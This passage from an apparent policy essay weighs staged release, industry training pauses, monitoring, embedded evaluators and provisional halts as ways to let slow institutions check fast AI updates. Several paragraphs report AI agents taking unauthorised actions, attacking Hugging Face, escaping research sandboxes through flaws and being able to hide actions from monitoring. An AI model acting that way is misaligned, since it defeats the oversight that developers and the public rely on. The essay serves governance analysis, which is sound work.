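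Developers do not usually hold a release at 1% for six months. The table below assumes that they hold it at 1% for 14 days and at 10% for another 14 days before releasing it fully, and that every later update keeps the fault.

| When someone finds the fault | Harmful conversations with staging | Without staging |
|---|---|---|
| Day 14 | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| Day 28 | 15,400 | 280,000 |
| Day 180 | 1,535,400 | 1,800,000 |

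Staging prevents 99% of the harm if someone finds the fault in the first stage, but only about 15% if everyone has to wait for the tribunal. The law could stop a release from expanding while a serious complaint is pending before the tribunal. A complaint on day 10 would then keep the update at 1%. Rivals might file complaints just to obstruct a competitor, so someone would have to screen complaints within a few days.

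### Harms that take longer than the trial

How the developer chooses the 1% also matters. If it picks conversations at random, the secretary of the tenants' association, who talks to the assistant ten times a day, would get the new version about once every ten days. That is too rarely for her to come to depend on it or to stop questioning officials' letters. If the developer picks 1% of users instead, each of them would use the new version all the time, but a two-week trial would still be far too short for habits that take months to form.

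The users in a trial may also like what is bad for them, as they did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Some harms appear only when nearly everyone has the change. A town hall has little reason to routinely request membership lists while 99 assistants in 100 still tell people to ask for the legal basis for such a request. It might start within a few months of full release, and no small trial could have shown this. A court or legislative committee that reviewed the whole year would be more likely to notice, which is a reason to keep slow checks even where staged release works well.

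### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work more than once. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

| What paused | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra's hacking skills | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
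| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic: parts of its training and testing | Claude's unauthorised actions during security tests | Mostly over by 1 September |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model got limited access to the internet | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Anthropic: the main stage of training for its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, from November to January |

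The companies themselves decided when each pause began, what it covered and when it was safe to resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring during the August pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

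The 11-day pause also led to repairs. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training. But it did not announce this until 23 October, so a regulator who relied on the announcement would have learned of the restart 22 days after it happened, a delay twice as long as the pause.

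Outside evaluators saw more, but they had no power to keep the pause in place. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, though METR and Redwood had not verified this.

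Anthropic used its delay to move staff into security and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". Tech Trenches is unimpressed, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. It concedes that the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It infers from this that Anthropic did move something, even though outsiders could not check the dates.

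Both companies' customers kept getting new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had since paused the general release of new advanced models. That pause comes closer to what a public reviewer needs, since an unreleased model cannot yet affect the public. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it chooses, and pausing new models does not prevent changes to the old ones.

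### "Pacing the Frontier"

By the start of September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). At least one signatory, the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate", according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. On that reading, companies would limit future acceleration, but courts and legislatures would still have less time per model than they have now.

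In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei hoped to gain perhaps an extra year or two. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, describes the essay as a reversal. Amodei had thought a well-known 2023 call for a pause was premature. He changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work within the companies, industry and democratic governments would jointly manage the pace, and there would be cooperation with China on safety while controls on chip exports stayed in place.

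Two extra years would help a legislature, but the European Union took more than three to pass its AI Act. If nobody used that time to draft a law, only the companies would benefit.

On 30 November, Amodei became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but outlines a law to slow it. One part would stop a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. Another would let the authorities block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set thresholds without matching progress in safety, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day waiting period that exempts safety and security work.

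The waiting period may slow research only slightly, because the company can keep using its previous model. Suppose the newest model makes researchers twice as fast as they are without AI, and the previous one makes them 1.8 times as fast. A 14-day wait would then set research back by about a day and a half, and a 90-day wait by about nine days. The wait would help more by giving time to examine a model before it helps train others. Under Anthropic's trial, though, Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work.

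OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures and that OpenAI's chief scientist admits they are hard to compare between companies. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Perplexity would also not detect a change in a model's values, because a model can become much more deferential to officials without getting any better at predicting text.

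Other critics thought both companies had asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of Amodei's list but doubts that the risk assessments and tests would have "teeth", because a company that wanted to game them probably could.

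By early December these were still proposals. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to slow down. If so, the missing step is a political decision. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials are making such decisions in private, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the choice to a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments.

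### The case for going faster

President Trump has argued for lighter rules, saying China might otherwise catch up. Amodei replies that tighter export controls would protect America's lead and give its companies time to be careful. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. That delay shows that a company can slow down alone, but not that it will when a rival is about to overtake it.

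OpenAI and Anthropic felt this pressure in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue, and both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI now argues that common standards would keep careful companies from losing ground, but such standards can also protect the companies that help write them. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that critics of Amodei's September essay worried about reduced competition and the influence established companies would have.

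Delay also postpones benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has responded to the claim that advanced AI would kill everyone by pointing out that everyone alive is already going to die, many of them soon, and that advanced AI might help prevent some of those deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 600,000 more deaths. But if the extra year cut the risk of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by even 0.01 percentage points, it would save about 800,000 lives on average. Whether delay would save lives overall therefore depends on whether people would use the year to make AI safer.

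The arguments that slowing down would help China or delay a cure for cancer apply mainly to pauses and to the pace of the whole industry, and hardly at all to a three-day trial of a new tone of voice.

Security fixes are a better reason to object to staged release. If a developer repairs a dangerous flaw for 1% of users first, the other 99% stay exposed, and attackers may work out the flaw from the repair. For months, slow distribution left most users of Brotli, a widely used data compression program, without easy access to a security fix. Its programmers fixed the cause of a flaw in the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but did not release a new version at the time. OpenAI later discovered that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on affected systems.

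OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the present is a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders an advantage over attackers. That argument supports giving defenders powerful tools early, but it does not require a developer to change the values of everyone's assistant as quickly.

### Models that nobody can recall

Staged release gives developers less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can first let a few people test such a model on its own servers, or publish smaller versions before larger ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But once it publishes a model's weights, it can no longer limit who uses that model or make anyone return to an earlier version.

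Suppose the developer in the tenants' case had also published its faulty model, and that downloaded copies handled 5 million conversations a day, 500 of them harmful. Even if the developer repaired its own service on day 14, the copies would add 140,000 harmful conversations over the next 280 days unless their owners replaced them. A tribunal might have to order thousands of owners to act, including some in other countries and some it could not identify.

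Open weights also help slow institutions, because the developer cannot change a downloaded copy. If a ministry runs its own copy, the model stays the same until the ministry changes it, so auditors can spend six months testing the exact version that officials use, and a court can examine that version years later. Publishing weights weakens checks on people who misuse a model, but it can strengthen checks on a developer that would otherwise keep changing it.

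A faulty update to a hosted assistant may last two weeks, but a faulty open-weight model can stay in circulation indefinitely. That is a good reason to wait a long time before publishing a model's weights.

### Lessons from stock market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges can stop a fast system without waiting for a slow institution to act. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The exchanges halted trading this way four times in March 2020.

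OpenAI's new monitoring works similarly. It alerts staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. By OpenAI's own account, staff carry out this pause, although Fortune (2026) described it as automatic. Anthropic's equivalent automatically ends a task when a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment.

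The comparison with stock markets is less helpful for value changes. Everyone can agree that a share index has fallen by 7%, but no such number exists for an assistant's values. A regulator could set a limit on one known fault, for example by halting a release if deference to officials rises by more than 5% in a test, but not on a fault nobody had thought of.

A stock exchange halts trading by other people, under rules that a public regulator has approved. An AI company that runs its own circuit breaker is like a trader who is allowed to decide when to stop trading. A fifteen-minute halt gives traders enough time to read the news and reconsider their orders, but no court or legislature could examine an AI system in that time.

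Circuit breakers can make a panic worse. China suspended its stock-market circuit breaker in January 2016, in its first week of use, after investors seemed to rush to sell before the next halt. A developer that expected a freeze on value changes might similarly rush to release an update before it had finished testing it.

Halting an AI release is in one respect easier than closing an exchange, because the developer can keep the service running by returning users to the previous version.

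### Quick to go back, slow to go forward

That option allows a rule that lets a developer undo a value change at once but requires it to introduce a new one gradually. For example, each new value change might have to spend at least three days in 1% of conversations before it could spread, while a rollback could reach everyone as fast as engineers could deploy it.

Even a short first stage could be worthwhile. Suppose, as before, that a good update prevents 500 harmful conversations a day and a bad one causes 10,000 a day for 14 days. For a good update, a three-day trial at 1% would allow about 1,500 harmful conversations that an immediate full release would have prevented. Catching a bad update in the trial would prevent about 139,700. The trial would therefore do more good than harm if at least 1 update in 95 was bad, compared with about 1 in 10 for a 30-day review of every update. The trial's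 figure assumes that three days are enough to recognise the fault. If the trial caught only one bad update in five, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 20.

The rule would need to define a rollback carefully. If any return to an old version counted, a developer that regretted making its assistant more cautious could bring back last year's deference to officials overnight and call it a repair. Developers should therefore be able to use the fast route only to restore a recent version that a reviewer has approved, and they would have to keep that version's security up to date.

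Security repairs would need a separate, faster release process, and preferably they wouldn't change the model's values. Avoiding such changes isn't always possible, as with Anthropic's June safeguard for Fable 5. A developer could release a repair like that to everyone immediately and have a reviewer examine its side effects afterwards. If the repair blocked too much, the developer would have to narrow it.

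An asymmetric rule also favours whatever values the assistant already has. If it has deferred too much to officials for two years, there may be no better earlier version to restore, so the improvement would have to go through the slow route. Hamilton accepted a similar drawback when he defended the veto. A regulator could reduce it for an assistant by letting a change spread faster when a court has ordered it or when independent tests show that the existing version is doing serious harm.

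The rule would give a public body more time only if someone other than the developer could use the fast route. If a developer liked a faulty update, it could finish the three-day trial, ignore the complaints and release the update to everyone on the fourth day. A regulator with access to the trial's results and the power to order a rollback could stop the release, but would have to decide within those three days.

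## Can the checking institutions be made faster?

Few public bodies could decide within three days whether to stop an update. In the earlier breakdown of a 180-day response, half the time passed before anyone noticed the fault. Four reforms could each shorten part of such a response.

| Reform | What it shortens | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline for reporting incidents | Notice | Everything after the report |
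| Evaluators who work inside the developer | Notice, and the gathering of evidence | The decision and the developer's compliance |
| A rule that triggers a response automatically | Standing and deliberation | Finding a fault that nobody thought to measure |
| A standing panel that can order a provisional halt | The wait for a first decision | Notice and the final decision |

### Reporting deadlines

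California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

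SB 53 is partly a way to collect evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices but lets public bodies verify their claims. That may help legislators with the pacing problem, but reporting does not stop companies from updating their systems.

SB 53's 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident. In the tenants' case, a developer that never noticed the deference to officials would have nothing to report. Even if it did notice, it might not have to report the fault, because the law mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks (those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage). The European code might cover the case, because it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental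 rights. But a developer that discovered the fault on the first day and used all 15 days would allow 150,000 harmful conversations before reporting it.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet tested the allegations, but if they are right, a broader duty to report might have alerted the state much sooner. Bonta sued 128 days after the breach began, under laws on unfair competition and public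 nuisance, and the binding orders he wants will take even longer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside an AI company may notice a fault before it affects anyone, which a reporting deadline cannot achieve. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, makes this argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release, too late to catch problems such as the Hugging Face breach.

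Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to do better. On 12 September 2026, in his essay calling for a slower pace, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, the two companies had made these arrangements:

| Evaluator | Developer | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture, a consulting firm | Anthropic | Its specialist AI business leads the work, and Anthropic pays |
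| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| METR | OpenAI | A study of misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, looking for models that secretly resist control |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults |
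| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic gave METR the broadest access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions of material such as customer data. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, but bank inspectors work for a public authority that can give orders.

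OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, a critic quoted in the article, said none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger called thezvi in earlier sections, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

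Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

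An evaluator with good access could catch the fault in the tenants' case before release by noticing that the new training data rewarded answers that pleased officials. But OpenAI's evaluators mostly look for models that deceive people or escape control, and an assistant that defers to officials because its developer trained it to does neither. METR might notice the fault because it can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but nobody has asked it to look for faults of this kind.

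Thorough evaluation also takes time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, used about 11 weeks of access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic says this work was separate from its new programme. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster, but METR could still publish its main conclusions. One of them, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, was that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

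None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. Apollo itself warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the programmes may achieve little if developers don't give the findings much weight. For now, the public learns of the findings sooner only if evaluators can publish quickly, and someone else still has to act on them.

### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger is a rule, agreed beforehand, that requires a specified response when a specified event occurs. People deliberate once, before any case arises, and nobody has to show standing when the event happens.

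Under American bankruptcy law, when a person or company files for bankruptcy, most creditors must immediately stop trying to collect what they are owed, without an order from a judge. A creditor who thinks this unfair can ask the court to lift the restriction. The rule works well because everyone can tell whether someone has filed.

A regulator could send the AI assistant 500 new letters from imaginary officials every day and require a rollback if it protected the tenants too rarely. Suppose the approved version suggests asking for the legal basis in 95% of cases. If the threshold for a rollback were a daily score below 93%, chance alone would trigger one about seven times a year. At 92%, this would happen about once every two years. An update that lowered the true rate to 80% would almost certainly fall below either threshold on its first day.

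The rule is much harder to apply when the measurement needs judgement. Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Even this tentative finding took weeks of work with confidential data, and METR published it 113 days after 15 July. A trigger that depends on such a finding is not automatic in practice.

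### A halt that lapses

A provisional halt is a stop that can be ordered quickly and ends unless a slower, broader body confirms it. It suits faults that nobody planned for, because the people who order it can use their judgement.

Courts have issued such orders for a long time. A US federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order before hearing from the other side if the applicant shows that waiting would allow irreparable harm. The order lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side consents. To keep the restraint in place longer, the applicant has to give notice, answer the other side's arguments and win a preliminary injunction. The person under restraint can ask for a hearing to end the order after giving the applicant two days' notice. The applicant usually also has to put up money to compensate that person if the order proves wrongful.

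Italy's data protection authority used a similar procedure against ChatGPT in 2023. On 30 March its president, acting alone because he considered the matter urgent, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Under the authority's rules, such an order lapses unless the full board ratifies it at its next meeting, which must be held within 30 days. OpenAI soon blocked access from Italy. In April the board set conditions for lifting the order, and on 28 April the service returned with new privacy controls. The authority could act quickly because it already existed and had a statute to enforce. But the order came four months after ChatGPT's launch, so the authority took longer to notice the problem than to act on it.

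In her essay *The 30-Day problem*, Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, suggests letting standing expert bodies make rapid technical decisions, within limits set by elected representatives and subject to later audit. She doesn't say what such a body would look like, but a small panel that could order short halts would fit her proposal.

### The tenants' case at two speeds

Suppose someone notices the assistant's new deference to officials on day 1. A three-member panel reads the evidence and orders a halt on day 2, and the developer returns users to the previous version. The halt lapses on day 16 unless a broader body, perhaps 50 randomly chosen citizens, confirms it. If they do, the halt stays in force until the tribunal rules on day 180. The citizens decide only whether people should have to live with the fault while the tribunal works out whether the developer broke the rule.

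| What happens | Harmful conversations by day 180 |
|---|---|
| No halt, and every update keeps the fault | 1,800,000 |
| No halt, and the next update happens to remove the fault | 140,000 |
| Halt on day 2, confirmed by day 16 | 20,000 |
| Halt on day 2, which lapses, and the fault returns until the ruling | 1,660,000 |
| Notice only on day 90, halt on day 91, confirmed | 910,000 |

A confirmed halt prevents about 99% of the harm that would occur if everyone waited for the tribunal. (These figures assume an instant rollback. One that took a day, as GPT-4o's did, would allow up to 10,000 more.) Without confirmation, the panel saves the tenants only 14 days. If nobody notices the fault for 90 days, even an excellent panel can prevent only about half the harm. A regulator might therefore do more good by spending the money for a faster panel on those daily letters from imaginary officials.

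The halt, like an expiry date, would have to apply to deference in every version of the assistant, because the next update is due on day 14, when the citizens may still be debating.

### Mistakes by the panel

A panel that decides in a day will sometimes halt a good update. As in the earlier examples, suppose a good update prevents 500 harmful conversations a day. Wrongly halting it for 14 days then allows 7,000 harmful conversations. A correct halt prevents at least 120,000, even if the next update would have removed the fault on day 14. By that measure, the panel should order a halt whenever it thinks there is at least a 1 in 18 chance that the update is bad.

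That low standard is reasonable only because the halt lapses after a short time, which limits the damage if the panel is wrong. If the panel's order lasted until the tribunal ruled, a mistake would allow 89,000 harmful conversations, and the panel would need to be about 43% sure.

The calculation leaves out other costs, such as losses to businesses whose products depend on the new version. A halt could also remove a security repair that came with the update, and one serious attack might outweigh everything in the table. The developer should be able to keep the repair if it can be separated from the rest of the update. Public funds could compensate for wrongful halts, as the applicant's money does in court, but a panel that had to worry about its budget might stop ordering halts.

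### Who controls the panel?

A panel of three is quick partly because two members can decide, which also means that anyone who wants to control it needs to win over only two people. A developer might win them over with the prospect of a job, and the panel would then find reasons not to act. A government might appoint loyal members and threaten a halt whenever a company displeased it, much as the Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing its June controls on Anthropic.

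Letting halts expire protects better against the government than against the developer. A vindictive halt ends after 14 days unless 26 of the 50 citizens support it. The panel could still wear a company down with repeated halts, but a rule against halting the same change twice without new evidence would prevent that. Expiry doesn't help if the panel fails to act, because there is no halt to expire. The law could require the panel to publish every request it receives and its reasons for refusing, and let the person who requested a halt go straight to the citizens.

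Independent members would be hard to find because the pool of experts is small and people move between jobs within it. Since working on the Carnegie report about SB 53, one of Ziosi's co-authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, but they do show that AI developers and the state recruit from the same pool. Commercial ties also raise doubts about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic when it became Anthropic's evaluator, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such arrangements. A ban on working for developers for a few years before and after serving would help, but it would shrink the pool further.

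### Can AI help people deliberate faster?

Fourteen days gives 50 citizens little time to learn the subject, especially if they have never heard of a system prompt. AI could help by explaining the evidence to them, sorting their questions and drafting statements for them to discuss.

The best-known experiment of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. People in Britain, usually in groups of five, wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to choose a statement, then revised it in response to the participants' criticisms.

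The experiments involved 5,734 people. When participants compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators, they preferred the machine's 56% of the time, a modest margin. Groups also tended to be less divided afterwards, and the revised statements took account of minority criticisms. However, participants wrote to a machine instead of talking to each other. The system also did not check facts, so if all five members of a group believed something false about the voting age, its statement could have repeated the error.

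Later work has examined whether people want such help and whether AI systems reason well enough to give it. In a 2025 survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to take part in a deliberation run by AI, and expected it to be worse. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook with several chapters on the subject. In one, Veri and colleagues test whether language models hold a consistent view of the arguments in a discussion and weigh trade-offs as human deliberators do. In another, De Liddo and colleagues argue that AI should help people keep track of evidence, concerns and unresolved disagreements, but not replace their judgement.

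That would save time on drafting and on finding the right document. It would not make the citizens read or think any faster.

### Agents that speak for citizens

Some researchers would go much further and let AI systems represent people directly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a powerful company's AI obtains permits for a project that will displace many people before they can respond democratically. Polls would be too slow. An AI regulator could guess from people's past preferences what they would approve, but Edelman and colleagues object that it would lack accountability and would assume that people never change their minds.

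They propose giving AI representatives a structured record of what people value and why, such as a moral graph. In an earlier experiment, people considered how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who was thinking about an abortion. Some first wanted it to tell her what the Bible says. After a chatbot asked what they cared about in such a choice, they talked about her being able to consult people with more life experience, or about her own relationship with her faith. Participants then judged whether moving from one of these values to another would make someone wiser in that situation. The graph combines these judgements, and an algorithm uses it to find the values judged wisest overall. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

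An AI representative with such a graph could negotiate with the company's AI in real time and publish reasons that people could audit later. In the tenants' case, it might read the update as soon as it came out and, in less than a day rather than 14, demand that the assistant ask for the legal basis of any request for names.

But the 89% were judging an exercise in which people had taken part and had time to reflect, not a machine that had made a bargain for them overnight. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical, and they list as an open question how such agents could remain legitimate when they act too fast for human oversight.

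Some evidence suggests that AI can predict people's answers. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent to imitate each one. On a standard social survey, the agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own two weeks later. But survey questions are familiar. The secretary of the tenants' association may never have considered whether she would hand over the list during a flood, so her agent would have to invent an opinion for her.

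### What people lose when they hurry

The Brooklyn Rail's *Two Slowness-es of Democracy* (2017) draws on Aristotle to argue that deliberation is slow by nature and that doing it fast is only guessing. The essay defends the slowness of people weighing reasons together, but not that of a legislature that has stopped listening. It accepts that a guess may sometimes be good enough when time is short.

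The two-speed design uses guessing in that way, since the panel guesses and the citizens deliberate. The objection applies more strongly to the second step. Suppose one of the 50 citizens thinks that tenants with nothing to hide should not mind being on a list. He might change his mind after listening to a woman whose landlord evicted her for joining an association. But she has to learn about the hearing, arrange to miss work and find the courage to speak, and he may need a few days to admit that he was wrong. If fourteen days is too short for this, the citizens should be allowed to extend the halt for another fortnight rather than be made to vote sooner.

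If AI agents settled the matter in seconds, he would never meet her. Their agreement might protect the tenants just as well, but nobody would have learned anything or consented to it. Of the three uses of delay, investigation is the easiest for a machine to speed up. People still need time to calm down, and those affected by a decision still need time to hear about it and object.

### When the checker uses the same model

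An AI system that helps a reviewer may share the faults it is supposed to find. If the tribunal used the developer's own assistant to read complaints, the assistant might judge it acceptable to help an official get a list of names. Using another company's model would help, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Developers train on much of the same text and often copy each other's methods. Hamilton's argument for several reviewers assumes that their mistakes differ, and the mistakes of two AI systems may differ less than those of two clerks.

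The best reply to both objections is to let machines gather the evidence and leave the decision to people. For example, an AI system could read within hours the 30,000 random conversations that the auditor in the tenants' case needed to check. About three of them would likely be harmful. If the system flagged those three and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones, it would pass on about 33. A person could read those in an afternoon and take them to the panel. The citizens would lose nothing from the added speed, because reading 30,000 conversations was not the part of deliberation that changed people's minds.

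Whoever chooses the evidence still has some control over the decision. If the machine missed all three harmful conversations, the auditor would see 30 harmless ones and conclude that nothing was wrong. Even if she also read 1,000 of the conversations it had rejected, she would have only about a 10% chance of finding a harmful one. She could instead write 50 conversations in which the assistant hands names to officials, mix them in with the real ones and count how many the machine flagged. If it flagged only ten, she would know to get a different machine. She would learn how far to trust the machine to catch deference to officials, but not how far to trust it to catch faults she hadn't thought to plant.
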